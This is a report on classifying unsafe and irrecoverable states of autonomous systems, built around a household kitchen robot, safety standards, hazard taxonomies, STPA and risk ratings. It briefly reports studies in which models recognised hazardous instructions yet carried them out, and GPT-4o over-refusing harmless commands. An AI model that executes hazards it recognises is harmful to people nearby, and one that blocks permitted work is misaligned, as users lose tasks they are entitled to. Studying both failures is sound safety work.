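# Classifying unsafe and irrecoverable states of autonomous systems when long-term effects are uncertain

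## What makes a state unsafe, irrecoverable or irreversible

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a while without a person directing each one, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that edits files. Before the system goes into service, its designers have to decide which situations it must never reach. They also have to find the situations from which it can no longer avoid those, which is harder because such a situation can look normal. Safety engineers do this with lists of hazards and ratings of risk. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error on a numerical reward) use mathematics, often with different words for the same thing.

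A useful running example is a household kitchen robot, an arm on a wheeled base that cooks, tidies and cleans. In the first case, it nudges a hot pan, which starts to slide towards the edge of the counter. In the second, it drops a blanket over a heater while tidying and moves on to the next room. In the third, it is told to scrub the sink and pours a bleach cleaner and an ammonia cleaner into the same basin, where the mixture gives off toxic fumes. In the fourth, it mops a wooden floor with a new product, and nobody has measured how the product affects the wood after two years.

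Most of what makes a state unsafe in a home is ordinary household knowledge. *HomeGuard* (2026) lists 33 safety principles for household robots, including keeping flammable things away from heat and never mixing cleaning agents. In an example from *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a model sees a photograph of a dirty sink with two bottles of cleaner beside it and is told to use "the cleaners available". The baseline model interpreted this as an instruction to use both.

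Designers cannot yet leave such cases to the robot's judgement. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let twelve vision-language models (models that take in images and text) control a simulated robot arm in hazardous household scenes. Ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked directly, but only two declined to carry them out in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the arm.

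### State, harm and the failure set

A state is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, as detailed as the analysis needs. The chosen level of detail limits which dangers any classification can detect. In a scene from *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, a user has the robot switch off a hob and then asks it to put an aerosol can there, insisting that the hob is now off. If the state records only the position of the switch, a hob that went off ten seconds ago is the same as one that has been cold since morning, and no rule based on that state can forbid putting the can on the first and allow it on the second. Recording the temperature distinguishes them. Chang and colleagues had to drop burning clothes, gas leaks and chemical burns from *SayDo*'s list of candidate hazards because objects in their simulator are rigid and have no temperature,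 contents or damage.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, gives the standard definitions of harm and hazard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the hot pan is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. The draft revision of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) covers only harm to people, not to domestic animals, property or the environment, so it would not cover damage to the wooden floor.

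The designer then turns harms into a failure set, the states that must never occur. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give as examples a robot colliding at speed with its surroundings, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient's blood glucose spiking. The set can include states that come before any injury. Chang and colleagues count a fire as soon as a tissue box rests on a lit burner, even if the box has not caught fire. The rule for the sink in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* applies as soon as an object containing ammonia is near one containing bleach. Such early boundaries are easy to check, but they also forbid some harmless states, such as two closed bottles side by side in a cupboard.

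### The car that can no longer stop

A state s is irrecoverable if it lies outside the failure set F (s ∉ F) and every available sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … eventually leads from s into F. A state is recoverable, or viable, if some sequence of actions keeps the system out of F indefinitely.

A car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with an obstacle 40 m ahead and no room to steer round it. Braking from speed v with constant deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. On a dry road the brakes might manage 8 m/s², which gives 400/16 = 25 m, so the car stops with 15 m to spare. On a wet road they might manage only 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 m. Under full braking it reaches the obstacle after about 2.8 seconds, still moving at 9 m/s. Before braking, the car has the same position and speed in both cases and has not yet hit anything, but its state is recoverable on the dry road and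 irrecoverable on the wet one. It needs a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² to stop within 40 m, and it may have no way to measure whether the road allows this before it brakes. If the state description includes friction, these are two different states and each can be classified correctly, but the car's sensors cannot tell them apart.

The available actions matter as much as the friction. An empty lane to swerve into could make the wet-road state recoverable again, while a delay of more than three quarters of a second before braking uses up the whole margin on the dry road. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots at work on a task, treats an unfinished task as the failure and finds that whether a moment counts as recoverable can likewise change with the available interventions and the remaining budget. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023)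 points out that once the designer has fixed the failure set, the actions and the dynamics (the rules by which one state follows from another), the recoverable and irrecoverable states follow uniquely. People who disagree about whether a state is irrecoverable usually disagree about one of those three inputs.

The sliding pan goes from first movement to impact in a second or two. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) marks four moments in each of 438 videos of household robot hazards: the first visible movement towards danger, a point of no return, a deadline for intervening 200 milliseconds before that point, and the impact. The pan passes the point of no return when the arm can no longer reach it in time. A fall from a 90 cm counter lasts about 0.43 seconds, and a monitor that detects the danger during the fall and halts the robot is correct but too late to prevent the impact.

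All this assumes that each action has one definite result. When outcomes are partly random, "inevitable" has to be defined using a probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a state viable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) keeps the system out of the failure set for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition is limited to T steps because no policy can guarantee safety forever under unbounded random disturbances. If δ is 1%, a state from which even the best policy fails 2% of the time within T steps is not viable, even though failure is far from inevitable. The choice of δ is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk.

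### What different authors call "safe"

Eisele and colleagues remark that the safety literature uses the term "safe states" inconsistently. Definitions differ mainly over states where failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state unsafe only if the user has listed it as unsafe, so a car about to crash is still safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) calls a state unsafe as soon as no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) put states where failure is unavoidable in a separate class, with the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb.

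The strictest and oldest of these usages comes from Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008). In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, they worked on gas turbines, where too much fuel sets off a damaging hum in the combustion chamber. They found that many states with acceptable readings led inevitably to damage, and they call those states "supercritical". They call a state "safe" only if no single wrong action could cause damage or make it unavoidable. A car 26 m from the obstacle on the dry road can still stop, but it could not after a tenth of a second without braking, so by their definition it is only "critical".

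| Work | Car has hit the obstacle | Crash now inevitable | Car can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | fatal transition | supercritical | critical or safe |
| Thomas and colleagues | safety violation, unsafe | irrecoverable, unsafe | safe |
| Tan and colleagues; Sue and colleagues | unsafe | irrecoverable | safe |
| Luo and Ma | unsafe | safe, irrecoverable | safe, viable |
| Eisele and colleagues | unsafe, unviable | safe, unviable | safe, viable |
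| *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States* | fail state | unsafe | safe |
| Usage from here on | unsafe | irrecoverable | recoverable, viable |

The last row avoids "safe" as the name of a class. ISO/IEC also advise against using the word on its own, but for a different reason. The public takes it to mean "protected from all hazards", when it can mean at most protected from recognised ones.

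### Irrecoverable and irreversible

A state is irrecoverable if no available action can keep the system out of its failure set, the states its designer counts as harmful. An action is irreversible if afterwards nobody can restore the earlier state or an agreed equivalent. When the kitchen robot cracks an egg into a bowl, the action is irreversible but leads to no harm. A state can also be irrecoverable even though the failure that follows is reversible. Suppose a car skids on ice towards the centre line, and its designer has put the wrong side of the road in the failure set. The state is irrecoverable because no steering or braking can stop the car from crossing the line. If the road happens to be empty, though, the car drives back into its lane a few seconds later and everything is as before. Mathematical models can obscure this difference. Thomas and colleagues model every failure as a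 state the system never leaves, which fits a crash better than a brief crossing of the centre line.

Mixing bleach with ammonia is irreversible once the liquids meet. Whether the resulting state is also irrecoverable depends on which states the failure set contains. If it contains only states where someone has been harmed, the robot may still have time to open a window and warn people to leave. If it contains every state with toxic gas in the kitchen, the robot has already entered the failure set.

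Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on who would undo it. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) classifies a rover's actions by what the rover can undo on its own, so damaging a connector is irreversible even if a crew could replace it. Other papers use the word differently. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal, which would include a robot stuck harmlessly behind a sofa. Pu and colleagues use "irreversible" for the time between the point of no return and the impact, which this report calls irrecoverable.

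### How long the harm takes to appear

Latency is the time between an action and the appearance of the harm it causes. The horizon of an analysis or a learned predictor is how far into the future it extends. When the latency is longer than the horizon, the analysis or predictor cannot detect the harm.

Tan and colleagues call a state k-irrecoverable if the system is certain to enter the failure set within k time steps whatever it does. The car on the wet road hits the obstacle after at most 2.8 seconds, so with ten steps per second its state is 28-irrecoverable. Much of the research on learning safe behaviour assumes an upper limit on k, which Thomas and colleagues call H*, so that failure follows within H* steps of entering any irrecoverable state. A planner with a perfect model that looks H* steps ahead can then avoid every irrecoverable state. The assumption is reasonable for the simulated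 walking and running robots that Thomas and colleagues tested, which typically failed by falling over. In those tests, a horizon of ten steps worked slightly better than five.

Raising the limit H* makes predictions less accurate, because each step feeds its errors into the next. It also makes the training signal worse, because the penalty for failure has to grow. Thomas and colleagues apply a penalty C for each step spent in failure, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. To outweigh anything the system might gain on the way to failure, C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty just above 0.1 is enough when H* is 10. When H* is 1,000, which is less than two minutes for a robot that acts ten times a second, the penalty must exceed 23,000.

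Harm that arrives late does not by itself violate the assumption. The blanket may lie on the heater for half an hour before it catches fire, but while the robot stands next to it, the state stays recoverable until almost the end. If the robot is a minute's drive away and nobody else is at home, the state becomes irrecoverable a minute, or 600 steps, before the fire. If the floor product attacks the wood, and rinsing stops helping once it has soaked in, the floor is irrecoverable the same afternoon, but the damage shows two years later, after about 600 million steps. No one extends a step-by-step prediction that far. Sue and colleagues do not assume a short limit, but they still have to end each training episode after a fixed time, because their penalty grows without bound as the episode gets longer. Their training therefore leaves out any harm that arrives after the episode ends.

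Delayed harm also undermines learning from experience. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that many safety mechanisms keep a running penalty that fades while no harm appears. If the penalty shrinks by a tenth at each step, about half a percent of it is left after fifty steps. When harm takes longer than that to appear, almost no penalty remains to deter the system from repeating the act that caused it.

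### What the designer may not know

An unknown quantity, such as friction in the example of the car on the wet road, is the mildest kind of ignorance. The designer knows that friction matters and roughly what values it takes, so the car can measure it or assume the worst and treat 50 m as the limit. A wrong model is harder to deal with. The formula v²/2a assumes constant deceleration, so if the brakes fade as they heat up, no single value of a gives the right answer. An effect nobody has thought of is the worst kind, because the model has no variable for it.

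*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) uses a model of two planets to distinguish epistemic from ontological uncertainty. If an observer models the planets as points but their mass is unevenly distributed, the model will make errors, although Newton's laws still hold. More detail about the mass would reduce these errors. The paper calls this epistemic uncertainty, which also covers unknown quantities. If there is a third planet the observer doesn't suspect, the whole model is wrong, and the paper calls this ontological uncertainty. It acknowledges that the boundary between the two is blurred. It treats pure chance separately, as aleatory uncertainty.

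The type of uncertainty matters because the remedies differ. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a catalogue of reasons to doubt a safety argument, more data can fill gaps in knowledge, while randomness calls for wider margins. Neither remedy does much about factors the designers don't know exist. Gansch and Adee doubt that backup components help either, since designers can build in only what they know, and they put more faith in monitoring the system once it is in service. Monitoring works well for a car fleet that reports its near misses every day, but less well for a mopping robot whose damage to floors takes two years to show, because by the first warning the robot has been mopping for two years in every house that bought it.

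Mixing bleach and ammonia is an intermediate case. A robot whose model contains no chemistry cannot represent the resulting fumes. But chemists have long known about them, so one entry in a list of forbidden mixtures is enough to cover this hazard, whereas no such entry exists for the new floor product.

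## Listing hazards from the catalogues that exist for robots

Most designers start from an existing list of hazards. Researchers have been writing about accidents with factory robots since the mid-1970s, according to *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020). In 1986 one of them, Jones, distinguished two main classes of danger. A robot that moves unexpectedly can hit someone, or it can trap someone against a machine or a cage wall. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has long used much the same classes, plus one for parts that break or fly loose. These kinds of harm happen at the moment of contact, so the blanket on the heater and the untested floor product fit none of the classes.

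Later catalogues are broader, but their gaps still matter because all further analysis starts from the list of hazards. PLC Academy's training guide *Risk Assessment Example with ISO 12100* warns that the steps after identification cannot deal with a hazard nobody identified. Likewise, if designers leave a burning blanket out of the failure set, no calculation will mark the last minute before the fire as irrecoverable, however well it models the robot.

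### The safety standards

ISO, the international standards body, arranges its machine safety standards in three levels. Type-A standards give principles for all machines, type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as noise or surface temperature, and type-C standards cover one kind of machine. A type-C standard takes precedence where it differs from the other two types.

The type-A standard, ISO 12100, contains both a procedure for finding hazards and a list of examples. The designer first defines the machine's limits of use, space and time, then looks for hazards in each phase of the machine's life, each state it can be in, and each way people might foreseeably misuse it. To help with this search, the standard groups example hazards by type. PLC Academy's list of the groups includes mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, substance and ergonomic hazards, and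 hazards from the machine's surroundings.

The draft revision of ISO 12100 has separate tables for hazards, hazardous situations and hazardous events. For the sliding pan, the hazard is the hot, heavy pan; the hazardous situation is a child standing under the edge of the counter; and the hazardous event is the pan falling off the counter. Separate tables give a designer more than one chance to notice the problem. Someone who skips "hot object" because every kitchen has hot objects may still notice "falling object".

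The standard covers slow harm to people. Certifico's *Informazione tecnica HSE* (2026), an Italian safety bulletin, reprints the opening of the latest draft, where a note to the definition of a hazardous situation allows for harm "immediately or over a period of time". Another note gives noise and unhealthy posture as examples of hazards present whenever a machine is in use. A separate ISO technical report (2016) lists the possible consequences of ergonomic hazards as discomfort, fatigue, disorders of the muscles and joints, and stress. In these examples the person is near the machine while the harm builds up. The delay is of a different kind when a blanket catches fire half an hour after the robot has left the room, since nobody needs to be near the robot at any point.

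ISO 12100 does not cover damage to property, but according to a note in the draft, the same process can work equally well for it. A designer who cares about the wooden floor can therefore apply the process to floor damage, though the standard doesn't require this.

The revision of ISO 12100, meant to replace the 2010 edition, has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the working group went through a large number of comments after a negative vote on the second draft. A third draft went out for a twelve-week vote on 20 July 2026. ISO's list of changes includes a reference, in the clause on identifying hazards, to the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence. This matters because if a robot keeps learning after its sale, a hazard list that was complete on the day of sale may be incomplete a year later.

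Industrial robots have their own type-C standard, ISO 10218, with one part for the robot and one for the application it works in. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* lists additions that include cybersecurity rules and classes of robot, each with requirements for how reliably its protective functions must work. Neither has much to do with delayed harm.

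For a household robot, the closest match is ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. The edition in force dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in mid-2026. The public draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots, in homes and in professional use. It excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices, anything faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots that have their own standards. But it applies to any robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so it covers the kitchen robot, which cooks and tidies as well as mops.

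The draft sorts hazards mainly by where they arise in the robot: its battery, start-up, shape, drive parts, emissions, motion, navigation and so on. For most hazards it lists the same steps in the same order: design the hazard out, guard against it, inform the user and check the result. Several clauses concern slow harm, covering posture, mental stress, the robot's own durability and, for wearable robots, vibration and strain on the joints. Apart from the robot's own wear, these are harms to the person who uses or wears the robot. Harm from something the robot has put in the wrong place would come under "Autonomous decisions and actions", a clause of about one page, compared with about eight for the clause on robot motion.

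An annex lists the significant hazards, and the scope states that it covers "all significant hazards" as that annex describes them. This is true by definition, so it is no evidence that the annex is complete. The introduction makes a stronger claim, that the hazards of service robots are "well recognized". That is fair for batteries, pinch points and tipping over, which engineers have studied for decades, but harder to accept for a machine that can pick up any object in a house and put it next to any other.

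BS 8611, a British guide to the ethics of robot design (current edition 2023), goes furthest beyond injury, covering psychological, social and environmental harm. Much of this harm, such as an elderly user's growing dependence on a robot, builds up over months with no single event that an accident report could record.

### Taxonomies from research

Standards committees base their hazard categories on accepted practice, while researchers can propose categories for robots that hardly exist yet. Four recent taxonomies show that the source of the categories strongly affects which hazards are listed.

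*Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* (Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues, 2025) uses categories from earlier literature to classify hazards in factories where people work beside robot arms without a fence. Hazards to the person are collision, crushing and trapping, psychological strain, and physical strain from repeated or awkward movements. Hazards from the system are malfunctions, sensor errors and synchronisation errors, where the robot moves before its human partner has finished. The taxonomy lists ways to detect and reduce each hazard. Manjunath and colleagues consider the two kinds of strain the greater long-term danger, and suggest monitoring them with wearable sensors and by tracking how fast the person works. This catches the harm as it builds up, when a rest break or a redesigned workbench can still help.

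Manjunath and colleagues tried out the taxonomy by imagining one assembly task in five versions, from a fenced-off robot to a robot and worker sharing a workpiece, and reasoning about which of their hazards would be likely in each. This shows that the categories are usable, but it could not reveal a missing one because they considered only hazards already on the list. The likelihood ratings also seem inconsistent. For a robot and a worker who share a room but not a task, synchronisation errors are rated as moderately likely in one part of the paper and as a low concern in another.

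*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that can do almost any job in a home. It sorts the robot's risks into contextual hazards, misalignment (behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm) and adversarial actors, who misuse or attack the robot. Contextual hazards range from "physical" to "semantic", depending on how much context is needed to judge them and how long the harm takes to arrive. An arm hitting a table is at the physical end because the robot can detect the danger from geometry alone. A blanket on a space heater, one of the paper's examples, is at the semantic end because the robot has to know what heaters are for.

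This is the only one of the four taxonomies with time to harm as an axis, though the paper gives that axis no scale or thresholds. The paper treats semantic hazards as the slower ones, which holds for the pan and the blanket. The bleach and ammonia are an exception, because recognising the danger takes knowledge of chemistry, yet the fumes form as soon as the liquids meet. Noise is an exception in the other direction, since a sound meter can measure it without understanding the scene, but the hearing loss may take years. A designer should therefore record separately whether a hazard takes common sense to recognise and how soon it causes harm, because the first is a poor guide to the second.

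The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether the taxonomy covers everything. Sinha and colleagues call it infeasible to enumerate all the semantic constraints, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. This conflicts with the ISO draft less than it appears to, because most of the draft's clauses concern the robot's own body, which has a limited number of parts. Sinha and colleagues are considering the unlimited combinations of objects, people and actions.

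*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) bases its categories on the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, and NEISS, a US database of injuries involving consumer products. It lists seven types of risk: fire, electrical, slips and falls, cuts, crushing and pinching, contamination or infection, and chemical or toxic exposure. These are divided into 24 patterns, such as something combustible near an open flame. People wrote the first scenarios for each pattern, and a language model produced variants. The researchers checked the resulting 2,400 or so scenarios by hand for realism and coverage.

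Injury records help designers avoid overlooking common accidents. They are weaker on slow harm, because NEISS collects its cases from hospital emergency departments, where people seldom go for damage that has built up over years. They also describe injuries that people suffered without robots, so accidents that only a robot would cause may be missing. The seven headings don't explicitly include burns from hot objects or injuries from falling ones, so a designer would have to stretch "fire" or "crushing" to fit even the hot pan.

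*EMBGUARD* adds the rule that a hazard and an action create a risk only in combination. A power strip under a potted plant is harmless until someone waters the plant, and moving the strip away is harmless too. Each scenario therefore records the type of risk, the arrangement of objects and the action. It does not record how long the harm would take, so an immediate spark and food poisoning two days later get the same kind of label.

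Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, turned a catalogue into part of the robot. Their system, SafeGate, has a language model examine every spoken or written command before the robot acts on it. The model works through a matrix of twelve cells, made up of three levels of context and four categories of hazard. At the task level it sees only the command, at the environment level it also sees a description of the scene, and at the user level it adds what is known about the person. The categories are:

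- physical, which covers injury to people and damage to objects;
- psychological, such as fear or loss of privacy;
- operational, where the task is beyond what the robot can do safely;
- consequential, where the action goes well but leaves a dangerous state behind.

Obi and colleagues adapted the categories from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. The consequential category matters most for late harm because it explicitly includes "conditions that increase future risk". For each hazard, the model records the mechanism, the severity, whether anything can prevent it, and its confidence, but not the delay before harm occurs.

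### The kitchen robot's four cases

The ISO 13482 draft starts from the parts of the robot, while SafeGate's matrix starts from the command and its setting.

| Case | Closest entry in the ISO 13482 draft | Cell in SafeGate's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Hot pan slides off the counter | Collisions | Environment, physical |
| Blanket dropped on a heater | Autonomous decisions and actions | Environment, consequential |
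| Bleach and ammonia in one basin | Substances and fluids; autonomous decisions and actions | Environment, physical |
| Untested product on a wooden floor | None | Environment, physical; nobody knows what to write in it |

The pan of hot oil is easy to identify as a hazard because it fits the ISO draft's definition of a "hazardous obstacle", an object that can cause harm if it comes into contact or collision with the robot. SafeGate's model would find it, provided the scene description mentions a hot pan near the edge.

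In the blanket example, every part of the robot works properly. The arm stays within its force and speed limits, nothing tips over and nobody is in the way. Only the clause on autonomous decisions applies, and its heading is so broad that it covers almost any bad choice. An entry helps designers if it makes them think of the danger. This heading is unlikely to make anyone think of a heater, but a question about what the robot leaves behind might.

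SafeGate's matrix includes that question, but the definition of safety behind it is narrower. A command counts as safe if nobody is exposed to a foreseeable hazard in any state from the plan's first step to its last. The fire starts half an hour after the last step, so the command counts as unsafe only if the covered heater is already considered a hazard and somebody is home. A designer who borrows the matrix should therefore add "blanket on heater" itself to the failure set, because the plan's states end before the fire starts.

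Whether the ISO draft covers a robot mixing bleach and ammonia depends on how literally one reads it. The draft lists "Substances and fluids" under the robot's emissions, along with noise and radiation. Fumes from two household products in a sink are not the robot's emissions in the ordinary sense, even though the robot poured the products. SafeGate would also miss the fumes at the task level, because "scrub the sink" mentions no chemicals. It can identify the danger only if the scene description names the two bottles and the model can predict what happens when their contents mix.

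The ISO draft, which is limited "primarily to human safety", doesn't cover the floor product. SafeGate's physical category does, because it includes damage to objects, but the outcome depends on which hazards the language model lists. People wrote SafeGate's library of hazard templates, each with conditions that would prevent the harm. If the model lists possible damage to the wood and no template fits, SafeGate blocks the task until somebody adds one, which nobody can do here because nobody knows which conditions would prevent the damage. If the model lists the missing knowledge as critical, SafeGate prompts the user, who doesn't know either. If the model lists nothing, which is quite likely for a product with no reported problems, SafeGate lets the robot mop, because it permits any task that no rule forbids.

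### What tests show about missed hazards

A fair test of a catalogue would collect hazards from another source, such as later accidents, and count how many the catalogue had already listed. None of the four taxonomies comes with such a test. *EMBGUARD* has a set of 329 test photographs, and five of the researchers devised the scenes and then checked one another's labels. But they devised the scenes to fit the seven risk types already in the taxonomy, so the set could not reveal an eighth.

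The experiments with SafeGate come closer, because they compare it with two systems that rely on narrower rules. RoboGuard checks plans against rules written in advance, and SELP takes its constraints from the wording of the command. Obi and colleagues gave each system 230 commands, of which 100 were unsafe. RoboGuard let through 39 of the unsafe commands, SELP 26, and SafeGate none.

A smaller test, of thirty hazardous tasks in a simulated home, shows where such rules fail. In ten tasks the danger came from a combination of harmless things, in ten from missing information, and in ten from the state the robot left behind. RoboGuard, using its ready-made rules, authorised 28 of the thirty, including every task in the last two groups. SELP authorised all ten tasks with missing information but refused most of those with dangerous after-effects, so a system can catch some late harm without a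 hazard matrix. However, because all thirty tasks were hazardous, a system that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate did. Obi and colleagues also point out that SELP's design assumes safe instructions, which makes it a weak comparison in a test of unsafe ones.

The results provide less evidence about the matrix itself, because GPT-4o, the language model inside SafeGate, also blocked all 100 unsafe commands when Obi and colleagues gave it a single prompt and no matrix. However, GPT-4o alone allowed only 43 of the 83 harmless commands, while SafeGate allowed 77. This suggests that a structured catalogue makes a model less likely to block harmless commands, which matters a good deal for a household product. The test was too easy to show whether a catalogue also helps a model find more hazards.

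However, SafeGate often failed to ask for clarification when a command was ambiguous, such as an order to bring someone a bottle without saying what was in it. Asking was the right response, and SafeGate did so in only 28% of these cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues attribute part of this to commands that SafeGate could resolve by reasoning, but they also write that its way of deferring "needs further work". This is the most worrying result for long-term effects, because information about them is usually missing.

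A language model can be unreliable when it fills in a hazard list in place of an analyst. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi and colleagues showed models a picture and a proposed action, and asked whether the action was risky and what the hazard was. The largest open model they tested, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, scored 51% for naming the hazard in computer-generated pictures and 27% in real photographs. Newer models may well do better, but a designer who lets a model propose hazards should still test it on photographs of real kitchens.

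### Going beyond the list with STPA

Manjunath and colleagues note that engineers traditionally find hazards through experience and precedent, but that there are few precedents for people working closely with robots. They suggest Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, as one way to address this problem. STPA looks for ways in which the commands that pass through a system could lead to harm, even if every part works as intended.

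The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a house fire, and the system states that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. In the kitchen, the user instructs the robot, the robot's planner commands the arm, and cameras provide feedback. The analyst then considers four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the kitchen robot |
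|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot leaves the room without taking the blanket off the heater |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The robot puts the blanket on the heater |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot pours the second cleaner before it has rinsed the first away |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot lets go of the pan before it stands firmly on the counter |

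The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The robot might put the blanket on the heater because its camera took the heater for a bench, or because the planner had no information on what heaters do. It might also have seen correctly that the heater was off, and a timer switched it on an hour later. A designer working from a list of robot parts is unlikely to think of the timer. Because of the timer, the rule should be "do not cover a heater", since "do not cover a heater that is on" would let the robot cover it while it is off.

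STPA also has limits, because it starts from a list of losses. If nobody lists damage to the floor, the four questions will never lead to it. The diagram matters just as much, because an analyst who leaves out the timer, or the neighbour who has a key and turns the heating up, will miss the causes they introduce. A checklist can help by suggesting losses to include, and BS 8611 and SafeGate's consequential category are better for this than a list of mechanical dangers.

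If the designer does list damage to the floor, the second row of the table requires them to specify the conditions in which applying this product harms this wood. The designer doesn't know those conditions, and STPA cannot supply them. But the analysis now includes an open question about a particular product and surface, which someone can ask the manufacturer or investigate by testing the product on a spare board.

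## Rating harm by severity, permanence and delay

The designer of a kitchen robot can easily list two hundred hazards using the catalogues and STPA, from a pinched finger to a house fire. Engineers decide which to tackle first by rating each one, usually for how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Several of their scales include the reversibility of the injury or damage, but not of the system's state. A light burn from a falling pan counts as reversible because skin heals, even if nothing could have stopped the pan once it began to fall.

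### Permanent injury in the ISO 13849-1 risk graph

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. Each safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes too close, must meet a required level of reliability, graded from a (lowest) to e (highest). At performance level c, a function must average fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and at level d fewer than one.

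An annex to the standard contains a risk graph, a tree of three two-way choices that leads to the required level. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains how to use it. The designer rates each hazard as if the safety function did not exist. For example, when rating the hazard of a robot knocking a pan of hot oil onto someone, the designer ignores a safety function that halts the arm whenever a person comes within a metre of a hot pan.

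The first choice is between slight injury, which is "normally reversible", and serious injury, which is "normally irreversible" or fatal. IFA tells designers to base this choice on the usual consequences of an accident and normal healing. For example, a burn from a panful of hot oil is serious because it usually leaves scars, while a few drops leave a mark for a week.

The next factor is exposure, which counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. For a robot that runs ten hours a day, a twentieth is 30 minutes. Exposure is rare in a household where people come near the hot pan four times a day, for ten minutes in all.

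The designer then judges whether the person could avoid the harm. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the current edition, any one of three conditions makes avoidance "scarcely possible": the danger arises too fast, there is no room to get away, or people cannot perceive the danger. Unskilled users and complicated operation count only when combined with other unfavourable factors. The pan falls in under half a second, which meets the first condition, and the graph leads to level d.

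| Injury | Rare exposure, avoidable | Rare exposure, hardly avoidable | Frequent exposure, avoidable | Frequent exposure, hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally reversible | a | b | b | c |
| Normally irreversible, or death | c | **d (hot pan)** | d | e |

Moving from a reversible to an irreversible injury raises the required level by two steps in every column, as much as the other two choices together. If the family often stands near the robot while it fries, exposure becomes frequent and the level rises to e.

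The designer may lower the level by one step if the accident itself is improbable. Since 2023 the standard's default assumption has been that the accident will happen, and anyone who wants the reduction must justify it in writing. IFA mentions reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines as evidence. A new type of household robot has no such history, so a careful designer would stay at level d.

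Two designers could still reach different levels for the same pan. ISO acknowledges that estimates vary because the criteria are subjective. The standard applies to small kitchen machines, but most of its examples come from stationary factory machines. The committee revising ISO 10218 tried to reduce the variation in estimates for industrial robots. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* describes an annex with compulsory risk parameters and thresholds, meant to give similar results for similar applications whatever method the designer uses.

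The choice about avoidance comes closest to the idea of a recoverable state, but it concerns the person, not the machine. IFA tells designers to ignore any help from the control system, since a fault there may be the cause of the accident, so a robot quick enough to catch the sliding pan gets no credit for it at this stage. Delay also enters the graph here, mostly as an advantage, because the operator has time to step aside if a machine moves slowly. That is reasonable for a slow arm in plain view, but designers have to remember that people cannot avoid a danger they cannot perceive, however slowly it develops, such as a blanket smouldering on a heater while the household sleeps.

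### Severity scales for people, property and the environment

Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list the four severity grades of another machinery standard, EN 62061. The lower two are for reversible injuries and the upper two for irreversible ones. The third grade includes broken limbs as well as lost fingers, although most broken arms heal. The top grade includes both the loss of an arm and death. On this scale, "irreversible" is closer to meaning "serious" than "permanent".

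MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, rates environmental harm partly by whether it can be reversed. Its top severity category, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact and losses of $10 million or more. Significant but reversible environmental impact falls in the second category, "critical".

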